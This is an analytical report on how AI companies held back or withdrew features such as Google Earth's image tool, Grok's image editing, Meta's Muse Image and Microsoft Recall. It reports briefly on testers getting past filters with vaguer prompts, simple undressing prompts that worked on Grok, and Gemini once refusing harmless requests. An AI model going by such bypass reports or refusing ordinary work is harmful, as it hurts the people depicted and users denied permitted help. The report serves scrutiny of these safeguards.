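ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) covers the July alerts. The October tool lets parents see topics from the past seven days but not the conversations. Parents can also choose a stricter setting that limits what their children can discuss with the assistant, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

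These tools cover part of what Meta promised in October 2025, but it is unclear whether they meet the condition for ending the pause. In describing the October tools, Hutchinson discusses the assistant but does not mention AI characters. It is also unclear whether the characters have returned for teenagers. If they have, Meta kept to the hold only if the promised character controls came with them. In either case, teenagers had already used the characters without those controls, so Meta did not hold back the original release until the safeguards were ready.

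### What the August agreement leaves out

Meta settled with the coalition of states on 26 August, eight days after the trial began in Oakland, and agreed to pay up to about $18 billion over ten years. The California Attorney General counted 51 attorneys general in the coalition, while Meta counted 52, including Texas.

The agreement does not appear to cover AI characters. Meta (2026) lists the agreement's terms for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, and none of them deals with AI characters. They include a default two-hour daily limit, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., muted notifications during school, hidden like counts and better age checks. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes the same main terms and does not mention the characters either. The strongest evidence comes from Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, who told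 Fortune he had hoped the settlement would include his state's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors".

The time limits might not apply to the AI characters, even indirectly. Meta exempted direct messaging from the daily limit and the night block, and people chat with AI characters on Instagram through messages. The exemption's exact wording would determine whether it covers messages to a chatbot as well as messages to friends.

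Torrez's office had won its ban in court earlier that month, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. The order protects only children in that state and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The order bans these conversations but not the characters themselves. Neither the agreement nor the order therefore forces Meta to keep the characters off for all teenagers, even in New Mexico.

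Meta still has legal reasons to be careful. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern". In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) expect states to put more pressure on chatbot developers. Torrez has been drafting a state law on chatbots and children.

### What the companies would have done otherwise

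One way to separate mixed motives is to imagine removing one reason at a time and ask whether the hold would still have happened. Lawyers call this a "but for" test. It is known to fail when either of two reasons would have been enough on its own, because removing just one changes nothing, which makes it wrongly seem that neither mattered.

Lawsuits probably made adult mode harder to defend, but they were not the only thing that stopped it. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI in August 2025, before Altman announced the feature. More lawsuits followed, and by March 2026 OpenAI was telling investors that they were among the main risks to its business. Even without the lawsuits, OpenAI's age check would have let through one minor in eight, and its model would have produced scenes that the company could not filter.

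If the investors had been enthusiastic, OpenAI would probably have continued working on adult mode, but a March release is less likely. The technical faults remained, and releasing sexual material to minors would have been dangerous for the company in any case. If OpenAI had had no other priorities, it could have assigned more engineers to the faults, which might have shortened the delay but would not have answered the advisers' concerns about adults.

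If the age check and the filters had worked from the start, OpenAI would probably have launched in December 2025 or soon after, before the advisers met in January and before investors' doubts became decisive. It had set a public date and cited its age prediction as the reason for missing it. Most plausibly, then, unfinished safeguards caused the first delay, and business reasons did much to turn that delay into an indefinite hold. The evidence for the business reasons is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources.

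Meta's case is easier to explain without safety rules. The company had known about the problem since at least the press reports of 2025, and it left the characters on for three months after promising controls. An upcoming jury trial about children's safety on its platforms was the clearest change in late January. Without the trial, Meta would probably have left the characters on until the new controls were ready, as it had planned in October.

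The close timing does not prove, however, that the trial caused the pause. Meta may have paused access because it realised in January that the controls would be late. It also paused access worldwide, which a case in one state did not require, although Meta faced other lawsuits and had its reputation to protect everywhere. Meta did not mention investors or rival projects in its explanation. The pause probably did the company little harm, since teenagers could still use its assistant. By the calculation at the start of this section, the pause is therefore weak evidence of a commitment to safety.

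Safety and business reasons sometimes overlap, though. Investors worried about adult mode partly because it could hurt people and bring lawsuits and bad publicity. In the earlier model of the cost of waiting, a company holds too rarely when it bears only a small share of the harm. Lawsuits and nervous investors raise that share, so a hold made for money can still protect the public. The Next Web similarly suggests that lawsuits, investors and internal dissent were beginning to correct OpenAI's course, but it questions whether this works reliably or only in the most visible crises.

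The motive still helps predict what a company will do next. A company waiting for a safeguard should end the hold when the safeguard works, but one waiting for lawsuits to pass may end it when they do, whether or not the safeguard works. A company that responds only to lawsuits and headlines also has little reason to hold back a feature whose victims are unlikely to sue or make the news.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

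The most useful evidence would be internal documents written before the decision. A record showing that OpenAI set a maximum error rate for its age check in 2025, and that the software failed to meet it, would strongly support a safety motive. A revenue forecast from the same period would show how much revenue the company expected to lose by waiting. Neither document is public. Lawsuits can make such records public, but plaintiffs choose which ones to emphasise, and companies often object that the selection is misleading.

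A company's later behaviour can also help show why a hold lasts, especially when one possible reason disappears and the others remain. If OpenAI's age check became far more accurate and adult mode still stayed off, the age check could no longer explain the hold, and the advisers' concerns, low profits or other priorities would be better explanations. If OpenAI brought the feature back without publishing the promised research, soon after a rival began to earn a lot from erotic chat, the hold would look mainly commercial.

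Differences between states could help show whether Meta is following its own standards or the law. A New Mexico court order prohibits romantic chatbot interactions with minors, and the national agreement appears to have no such rule. If Meta brings the characters back for teenagers and applies this restriction only in New Mexico, that would suggest the law was the reason. Applying it everywhere would be harder to interpret, because Meta might be acting on principle, preparing for similar lawsuits elsewhere or avoiding the expense of running two versions.

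## Whether switching a feature off after release limits the harm

A company that can withdraw a feature within minutes has an argument against holding it back. If early users find something dangerous, staff can switch off the feature flag, and the harm ends after a few hours instead of continuing until the safeguard is ready. In the earlier model of waiting, the loss from early release is L + hT, where T is the wait for the safeguard. Withdrawing the feature after a much shorter time t reduces the loss to L + ht. This loss is small as long as the company reacts quickly, the switch stops all the harmful use and little of the harm is irreversible.

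Google, Meta and X each withdrew or restricted an image feature in 2026. Google took about 30 hours and Meta about 77, while X applied its main restriction two weeks after misuse surged.

### Google Earth's image tool

On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to the web version of Google Earth that could alter its satellite and aerial pictures. A user zoomed in on a place, clicked "Create image" and described a scene, and Google's image model Nano Banana 2 redrew the view with that scene in it. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, suggested that teachers could show pupils Pompeii before the eruption and architects could show clients a finished building. Google opened the tool to web users worldwide on the first day, without a trial group.

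Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher who investigates events using public sources, tried it that evening. He added refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR's reporters then made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol. Reporters at the news agency AFP made images of an explosion in Paris and an Islamic State training ground in Syria (The Straits Times, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, 2026).

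People could already make fakes like these with other software. The particular worry was that journalists and human rights investigators use Google Earth to check whether other pictures are real. They match a rooftop or a line of trees in a video to the satellite view and often publish a screenshot as proof, and a fake from the same program would look just like one of those screenshots.

Google had built some safeguards. Its help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, said that users could not download the pictures or share them outside Google Earth, and that every picture carried a visible and an invisible watermark. But anyone could take a screenshot, and Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* noted that the visible watermark was easy to crop out.

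Google first responded to the criticism by defending the tool. It pointed to its invisible watermark, SynthID, and said that anyone unsure about a picture could ask its Gemini app or use Lens, its visual search tool (The National, 2026). These checks protect only people who are already suspicious enough to use them, and they did not always work. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reported that Google's own verification tool found no SynthID in van Ess's pictures, and that BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, got Gemini to call its fakes real. According to a note X displayed under Google's post, SynthID marked only the AI-generated parts of a picture, which made up less than a quarter of the tested examples.

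Even a label that everyone sees may not be enough. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that ordinary disclaimers often fail to stop people from following a chatbot's harmful advice (*Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, 2026). Her research is on text, so it supports the point about pictures only indirectly.

Google also said it blocked harmful topics. BBC Verify found that slightly vaguer prompts got past the block, and Tech Brew could still add a nuclear plant to Iran on 31 July.

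Later that day Google withdrew the tool. It said professionals had used it for "a range of useful purposes" but other people were sharing screenshots that seemed to break its rules. *Nano Banana image generation comes to Google Earth* (Bonk, 2026) had reported the launch at 12:30 UTC on 30 July, and NPR reported the withdrawal by 18:15 UTC the next day, so the tool was available for about 30 hours. Google probably spent most of that time deciding whether to withdraw it, because van Ess had shown the problem on the first evening and Google was still defending the tool a few hours before the withdrawal.

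Google said it was rolling the feature back "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails". That made the rollback a hold, but Google did not say which guardrails it meant or when they would be ready. It also did not immediately answer when Hong asked whether the tool would return. Google Earth's release notes mention no return up to 30 November, but this is weak evidence because they do not list the July launch either. A return would have a precedent. The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* says that Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people in 2024, after historically inaccurate results, and later rebuilt the safeguards.

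### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

Three weeks before the Google Earth launch, Meta withdrew a feature of its new image generator, Muse Image. The feature let users of the Meta AI assistant type the name of any adult's public Instagram account and make a new picture from that person's photos. Meta switched it on by default for public accounts. Account holders could opt out, but they were not told when somebody used their photos, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

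Meta told Axios that the generator had protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people", but these did not address the main complaint, that Meta had not asked the people in the photos for permission. On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the union called anything short of a clear opt-in unacceptable. Alexandr Wang, who heads the Meta division that built the model, told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be".

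Meta published *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) at 11:05 a.m. Pacific Time on 7 July. At 3:45 p.m. on 10 July, 76 hours and 40 minutes later, Meta updated it to say that the Instagram function had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. Meta didn't promise an improved version or name a safeguard that would allow the function to return, so this was a withdrawal rather than a hold until safeguards were ready.

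It is hard to say how much harm Meta avoided by acting within three days. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that Meta did not disclose how many pictures people had made or how many accounts they had used. Meta left the rest of Muse Image running. Users can still upload photos and blend them into new pictures, so someone can presumably save a stranger's photo from Instagram and upload it by hand. That takes more effort than typing a username, which should reduce casual use, but it does not stop a determined person.

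### Two measurements of Grok's images

X took much longer to act after misuse of Grok surged on 31 December 2025. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 9 January that only paying subscribers could still generate or edit images, a change that Conger and colleagues date to 8 January. On 14 January, X announced the block on putting real people in revealing clothing.

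Before these restrictions, Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, examined the images that the Grok account posted on X over 24 hours. Oh estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, or 85% of everything it made. The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour in the same period.

Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, looked at a longer period but measured the content of the images rather than the rate. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Google's Gemini model classified more than 20,000 images for the analysis. Some 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these people appeared to be women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger, but that group includes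 18-year-olds, who are adults, and a model's estimate of age from a picture is uncertain.

The 85% and 53% shares are not directly comparable. Oh counted images that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, while Bouchaud counted a style of clothing, which could include an ordinary beach photo. The periods also differ, since Bouchaud's sample began six days before the surge. Neither figure measures how many of the people pictured had consented, and neither includes images that users made privately in Grok's own app or on its website.

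Oh's rate is fairly close to the roughly 8,000 an hour implied by the count from Conger and colleagues. The shares differ more, because Conger and colleagues found many more images in total and classed only about 41% of them as sexualised women. A rate of several thousand sexual images an hour is therefore well supported, but the share of Grok's output that was sexual remains uncertain.

### What X's restrictions left open

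Critics doubted that charging for the feature would help. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying offenders afterwards doesn't really limit the model itself. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted with explicit fakes, said that many of the accounts responsible were already verified. The restriction therefore left those accounts with access to the feature.

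The restrictions of 14 January went further, yet they applied only in some of the places where people could use Grok. The table follows the wording of X's statement in Kapoor's report:

| Where people used Grok | Editing photos of real people into revealing clothing | Generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear |
|---|---|---|
| The Grok account on X | Blocked for all users | Blocked where it is illegal |
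| The Grok chatbot inside X | Not mentioned | Blocked where it is illegal |
| Grok's own app and website | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Grok account mattered most because it posted its results publicly. But a user could make an image in the separate app and upload it to X.

Conger and colleagues still obtained leotard pictures, and IBTimes UK found explicit material in June, which confirms that the restrictions were incomplete. Neither repeated Oh's 24-hour count, so their findings do not show what share of the earlier harm continued.

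### The harm before and after a rollback

A simple sum separates the effect of acting late from the effect of an incomplete switch. Suppose a feature produces r harmful images an hour and the company switches it off after t hours. Suppose also that the switch stops a share c of the harmful use, and that the rest continues for another u hours. The total number of harmful images is then

**rt + (1 − c)ru**

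The harm includes what the feature produced before it was switched off and what still gets past the switch afterwards. At Oh's rate of 6,700 images an hour, the feature would produce about 160,000 images in one day and about 1.3 million in the eight days X took to impose its first restriction.

The next table adds what would happen in the 90 days after the feature is switched off. It is only an illustration, because the rate comes from Oh and the shares are invented.

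| Switch thrown after | Stops everything | Stops 99% | Stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 160,000 | 310,000 | 1.6 million |
| 8 days | 1.3 million | 1.4 million | 2.7 million |

A company that stops all the images after eight days does less harm over this period than one that stops 90% of them within a day. If a switch comes t days after release and stops a share c of the images, the number that get past it equals the number made before it t/(1 − c) days after the switch. For a switch that comes after one day and stops 90%, that is ten days later. Speed therefore matters most when the switch stops nearly all the images. Otherwise, a company should look for the remaining gaps, however quickly it acted.

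This calculation holds only if the rate is constant, which is rarely true. Grok's output rose steeply after Musk's post, and misuse of a feature may fall as fewer people talk about it. Some users also move to whatever the company has left open, so switching a feature off stops a smaller share of the misuse than it seems to. Without figures from X, outsiders cannot estimate that share for Grok.

The sum also treats every image as equally harmful. That is reasonable for undressing images, since each one has a victim, but not for fake satellite pictures. Thousands of invented shopping centres harm nobody, but a single convincing fake can have an effect within minutes. In 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled financial markets. Even a rollback after 30 hours may come too late for harms like that, and the number of hours before a rollback is a poor measure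 of the damage.

### Why a switch can be incomplete

Switching a feature off closes one route to a model, and large companies usually build several. PetaPixel's *Google Rolls Out Pro AI Image Features for Everyone* (2026) reported in March that Nano Banana 2 also runs in the Gemini app, Google Search and Google's advertising tools. Someone can also take a screenshot of Google Earth and ask another image tool to alter it.

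People had done something similar before the Google Earth tool existed. Early in the war between the United States and Iran, the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted a picture of what it called a destroyed American radar in Qatar. DW found that the picture was fake and that the post had more than 950,000 views. According to BOOM, the forger had altered a real Google Earth view of a US Navy headquarters in Bahrain, which investigators recognized because every parked car was in the same place. NPR reported that the forger also appeared to have used Google's AI.

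People could still fake satellite pictures after Google removed the button, so the rollback achieved less than it seemed to. The button had also added less danger than some critics suggested, because it only saved effort. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that a one-click tool streamlines the process and would probably make such fakes more common. Without the button, faking a picture takes more effort again, which probably deters people who want a quick joke or a viral post more than it deters a government.

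A restriction that applies only in some countries, like X's block on underwear images, does not stop users elsewhere from making pictures of people who live in those countries. If users everywhere can still see the pictures on X, the law of the victim's country does little to limit the harm. Users can also disguise their location. To protect the people in the pictures, a company would have to apply the rule according to where they live, which an image generator usually cannot know.

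Finally, switching off a feature does not delete what people have already made with it. Victims of the Grok images told Nolan that X had left many of their reports unanswered and that the images were still online. OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in an incident database, notes that opting out of Muse Image did not remove pictures that others had already made of Instagram users. A company can find and delete such images on its own service, but this is a separate task and takes longer than switching the feature off. It cannot delete copies that people have downloaded or posted elsewhere.

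### The damage to trust

Critics of the Google Earth tool argued that its worst effect was to cast doubt on genuine images, which it could do even if nobody used it to make a fake. Van Ess wrote that an official could now dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI, and that to do so the official "needs everyone to know the tool exists". Ross Burley, who directs the Centre for Information Resilience in London, told AFP that trust in satellite imagery "could be irrevocably damaged overnight". If they are right, most of the harm belongs in L, the irreversible loss caused by the release itself, and no rollback could have reduced it.

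The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Officials could already dismiss satellite pictures as AI before July 2026, and they could cite the Tehran Times fake as a real example. The withdrawal also received wide coverage, so people who heard about the tool may have heard that it was gone. Burley and van Ess made their predictions within a day or so of the launch. Testing them would require a measurement, such as a survey of trust in satellite pictures before and after. But Google itself seems to have taken the risk seriously, since it said in its statement that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world".

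The tool probably did little direct harm in its 30 hours. Researchers and journalists made most of the published fakes to show that they could. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies pictures from conflicts, reported that people were already inventing military positions and relabelling buildings as schools, but it did not point to a fake that had fooled a large audience. The rollback may therefore have worked fairly well against direct misuse. Luck also played a part, because the first people to find the fault wanted Google to fix it and had large audiences (Van Ess's post had more than 2.4 million views).

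Google and Meta acted quickly because prominent critics complained publicly about features that had been out for hours or days. When strangers digitally undress people in private images, the victims have no comparable audience, and many do not know that the images exist. A company that waits for public complaints before switching a feature off will react slowly to harms like these, even if it can switch the feature off quickly.

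### What a test before launch would have found

The case for releasing first is weaker if the company could have found the fault beforehand. A small test would have been enough to find the Google Earth fault. Van Ess typed a handful of prompts, and the tool refused none of them. If even half of such prompts succeed, a tester who tries ten has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one alarming picture (1 − 0.5^10). The company would also have learned how investigators would react if it had spent an afternoon with a few who use Google Earth in their work.

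It is unclear whether Google ran such a test. Evan Hill, a visual investigator at the Washington Post, wondered "how or if this idea was red teamed internally". *Red teaming* means having testers attack a system as a malicious user might. Horowitz does not mention risks or tests in the launch post. Google's block on harmful topics suggests somebody had thought about misuse, so the company may have found the fault and thought the watermarks were enough. In that case it misjudged the watermarks, and more testing of the image model would have helped only if the testers had also tried cropping and screenshots.

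Meta could have identified the problem without a test, because its staff chose the default setting and knew that account holders would not be notified. OpenAI had provided a recent example of a different approach in September 2025, when it gave Sora's cameos a consent step. PPC Land concludes that Meta's internal review did not fully anticipate the public's reaction. Meta could have gauged that reaction before the launch by asking a few hundred Instagram users or the actors' union. With even less effort, its reviewers could have checked whether the people in the pictures had agreed.

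The Grok prompts were as simple as "remove her clothes", and a tester could have tried them on the first day. Bouchaud also found images of more than 350 public figures, about a third of them political, and took this as a sign that Grok had no apparent guardrails against propaganda either. When Nolan reported on the restrictions, xAI sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", from which outsiders can't tell what it had tested. Other companies publish more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), released that September for an image tool, describes safeguards based on the previous version's and additions for new risks.

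Anyone who looked could therefore have found all three problems without millions of users. This is a reason against releasing to everyone and relying on a rollback, but not against staged release. A trial with a few hundred people, including some invited critics, would probably have exposed the same faults with fewer images and less publicity.

A test would have been much worse at predicting the scale. Grok's rate of thousands of images an hour depended on Musk's post, on users copying one another and on a chatbot that published its results to a large social network, so no tester working alone could have measured it. But xAI did not need to predict the rate to see that the feature would undress strangers on request. And if a company cannot predict how fast misuse will spread, it cannot know in advance that its rollback will be fast enough.

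## How often holds last: a count of known cases

No published dataset appears to count how often AI companies hold back a feature and how those holds end. The three main AI incident databases do not track this, and neither do the recent studies that draw on them. Some of those studies do count withdrawn AI systems, and their gaps help explain what a count of holds would need.

### What the incident databases record

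The three databases are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which all rely mainly on news reports. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 entries from the three and used a language model to extract what companies, courts and others had reportedly done in response. The model found a response in about 71% of the entries. Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of the entries with a classified response included a restriction, such as switching off a feature or blocking a service in one country.

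That share doesn't measure how often companies hold features back. The category includes a change in how ChatGPT answers questions about personal problems, which didn't remove any feature. Popchanovska and colleagues also did not check whether companies did what they had announced. Most importantly, they used one article for each entry, normally the first that the database linked. An article from the week a company withdraws a feature can't include the feature's return six months later.

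The databases have the same gap. The OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* classifies the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, but has no field for whether the feature returned.

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) found 47 permanent or long-term withdrawals among 1,060 AIAAIC entries, or 4.4%. They warn that it is often unclear whether a withdrawn feature stays retired, and that similar functions may reappear in a modified form. The count is also uncertain because a language model coded the entries, and its labels matched those of human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample. Because withdrawals are so rare, even a low rate of false positives could greatly inflate the count. If the model had wrongly flagged 2% of the entries without one, about 20 of the 47 would be mistakes.

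The closest match is *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), in which Chappidi and Singh examine why organisations abandon AI systems. In October 2025 they searched 2,109 AIAAIC entries for responses such as "pause", "suspension" and "withdrawal" and found 143. They then removed 52, some because no AI system was involved and others because the organisation had only updated the system or had brought it back. Excluding systems that were brought back makes sense in a study of abandonment, but it removes the most useful cases for a study of holds, since a hold can be kept or broken only if the feature is eventually released. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), an earlier study, likewise follows 40 abandoned algorithms through six phases, the last of which is "death".

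Even simple counts from these databases can be unreliable. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so an incident that stays in the news for months can appear as several entries. Many other harms are never recorded in a database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent", and research on what happens to a feature after an incident has barely begun.

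### Rules for a new count

The count below is therefore this report's own. It includes a case if the company publicly said it was holding back or withdrawing a named AI feature for a safety or privacy reason, and if later information gives at least some idea of the outcome. The count uses the definitions of kept and broken holds given at the start and adds two outcomes. A feature is *dropped* if the company withdrew it without promising a return, and *still off* if it could still be released but, as far as is known, has not been.

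The reason for a hold matters because companies stop AI projects for many reasons. TechInformed, a technology news site, compared several cases from 2026 and found causes ranging from teenagers' safety to data centre planning. The rules exclude whole models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI called off, according to CBS News. They also exclude features withdrawn for poor quality. Scott's *Your Users Are Voting No on Your AI Features* gives the example of LinkedIn, which replaced a tool that rewrote users' posts with a simple proofreader.

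Some cases can't be counted because there is too little information. Scott also describes an AI photo tool that Tinder, the dating app, paused after users complained that it had altered their faces, in one case adding teeth. Tinder's condition for bringing it back is unclear. It is also unclear how far OpenAI has extended access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions. OpenAI's refusal to let ChatGPT name people in photographs never had a stated end condition, so it isn't a hold.

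Two of the qualifying cases, Gemini's images of people and Apple's news summaries, are borderline because their inaccurate results could be seen as a problem of poor quality. The count includes them because the errors misrepresented real people and events to the public. A stricter reader could leave them out, so this section gives the shares with and without them.

If a company promised only "improvements", the hold counts as kept when the feature came back with any visible new protection, a rule that also favours the companies.

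### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with a chip for running AI. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and extracts the text, so users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to release it with the first of these computers on 18 June.

Security researchers obtained the software early and found that it stored this record with very little protection. *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* reported that any user of a PC could read every other user's screenshots, even without administrator rights. Recall also did almost nothing to remove sensitive information. A thief or a malicious program would have found months of passwords, messages and bank statements in one place.

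On 7 June Microsoft promised three changes before the release. Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to set up Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove that they were present before they could search. The computer would decrypt the stored data only after that check.

Six days later, Microsoft decided that this was not enough for a June launch. It said in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that volunteers in its Windows Insider Program would test Recall first, "in the coming weeks". Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms Windows Recall for Copilot+ PCs is still coming* reported that the new date was in October, but Microsoft missed that date too. According to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024), the test began on 22 November, five months after the update, and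 reached volunteers with AMD and Intel processors on 6 December.

Microsoft released Recall generally on 25 April 2025, 311 days after the original date, although users in the European Economic Area had to wait longer. The release included all three promised changes, and Windows Central described further protections that Microsoft had added. Recall now kept its data in an enclave, an area isolated from the rest of Windows, and the data could be read only with a key released when the user passed the Windows Hello check. Users could remove Recall completely, and a filter was meant to keep card numbers and passwords from being saved.

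Microsoft kept this hold, and it is one of the easiest to verify because the company named specific safeguards in advance and anyone with a suitable computer could check for them. But the safeguards have had weaknesses. When Tom's Hardware tested the filter during the trial in December 2024, it worked on some shopping sites but missed a card number typed into a text file. The Register, a technology news site, still found gaps in the released version in August 2025. By then Signal, the encrypted messaging app, had started blocking Recall from capturing its windows.

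Holding back Recall reduced the risk considerably but did not remove it. In April 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah, who had written a tool to copy data from the first version, published one for the new version. It waited until the user had passed the Windows Hello check, then collected the data as Windows sent it to a less protected program. Microsoft replied that the tool did not break through any security boundary. Even on Hagenah's account, an attacker now needs malicious software on the computer and a user who opens Recall, whereas in 2024 the files were simply readable.

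Outside researchers also deserve much of the credit for the hold. Microsoft had announced a launch date for Recall and changed its plans only after the researchers published their findings. If they had obtained the software a month later, Recall would probably have been counted among the features withdrawn after release.

### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024, and on 22 February it stopped the app from producing pictures of people. The pause was a response to complaints about pictures of historical figures, including people of colour shown as Nazis or as founders of the United States (Fortune, 2024).

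Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a variety of people, so that requests for a footballer would not always produce someone of the same ethnicity, but had not allowed for requests where variety was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped this would take a couple of weeks.

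On 28 August, 188 days into the hold, Google announced that pictures of people would return over the following days with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users writing in English. Google said it had improved its test sets and had testers attack the system. The feature would not create photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of children, or very violent or sexual scenes.

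The hold counts as kept because Google replaced the model, described new tests and began with a limited group. However, the most specific safeguards addressed a different problem. A ban on identifiable people prevents deepfakes but doesn't make a picture of an 18th-century politician historically accurate. On accuracy, Google assured the public that it had tested the feature but gave no error rate from before or after the hold.

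The classification also describes each feature only as it was on the day it returned. A year later, in August 2025, Google gave Gemini an image editor, Nano Banana, that could alter users' photos of themselves and their friends while preserving their likeness. A company can keep a hold and later relax the restrictions that came with the release. That may be reasonable if other safeguards have improved, but a count of holds would not show the change either way.

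### Apple's news summaries

Apple's iPhones can combine several notifications from an app into one short AI-written summary. In December 2024, soon after the feature reached Britain, the BBC complained about a summary of its news alerts that falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name and logo, so readers had good reason to think the BBC had reported it. Other false summaries followed, including one that announced the winner of a darts final before the match.

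Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications were summaries. On 16 January 2025 it switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and the change reached the public on 27 January. Apple said these summaries would return in a future update once it had improved them. It left summaries on for other apps but put them in italics.

Apple restored news summaries in a test version in July 2025 and released them to the public with iOS 26 on 15 September, 231 days after withdrawing them. Users now chose separately whether to get summaries of news and entertainment. The screen offering this choice included a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning, and advice to verify the information.

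Under the lenient rule this counts as a kept hold, but it is the weakest in the count. Apple had promised improvements without defining them, and it published no figures showing that the new summaries were more accurate. A warning helps readers who remember it months later, when a false headline appears on their locked screen. It does much less to protect the BBC or the person in the headline, neither of whom chose to turn the feature on. If Apple's promise meant fewer false summaries, outsiders cannot tell whether Apple kept it.

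### The cases and their outcomes

Fifteen cases meet the rules. For holds before launch, the time off starts on the date the company could or should have released the feature, usually its planned launch or the launch of the product it belongs to. The two attempts to let Sora users upload pictures of people count as one case.

| Feature | Held or withdrawn | Safeguard promised or added | Time off | Outcome |
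|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before launch** | | | | |
| DALL-E 2: uploads of faces | April 2022 | Detection of misuse | 5 months | Kept |
| GPT-4: image input | March 2023 | Refusals to identify people, filters for text in images | 6 months | Kept |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine | March 2024 | Proof of the speaker's consent, list of blocked voices | At least 12 months | Still off when last reported |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | June 2024 | Better refusals, preset voices | 3 months | Kept |
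| Microsoft Recall | June 2024 | Opt-in, Windows Hello, encryption | 10 months | Kept |
| Sora: uploads of people | December 2024 | Statement of consent, stricter filters, watermark | 15 months | Kept |
| Claude's browser agent, for most users | August 2025 | Defences against hidden instructions | At least 4 months | Kept |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | December 2025 | Age check, later research on attachment | At least 9 months | Still off when last reported |
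| **After launch** | | | | |
| Gemini: images of people | February 2024 | More testing, limits on content | 6 months | Kept |
| Apple's news summaries | January 2025 | Separate choice, warning | Nearly 8 months | Kept |
| Character.AI: open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | None for a return | – | Dropped |
| Grok on X: edits of real people into revealing clothing | January 2026 | None for a return | – | Dropped, with gaps in the block |
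| Meta's AI characters for teenagers | January 2026 | Parental controls | Unclear | Still off, as far as is known |
| Muse Image: pictures from public Instagram accounts | July 2026 | None for a return | – | Dropped |
| Google Earth's image tool | July 2026 | "Stronger guardrails" | At least 4 months | Still off |

Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, is the only case not covered earlier in this report. In October 2025, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November.

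The choice between the last two outcomes depends on whether the company said it planned to bring the feature back. Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, reported that Google planned to do so, so its tool counts as still off. Meta made no such promise about Muse Image, so that case falls under the other outcome.

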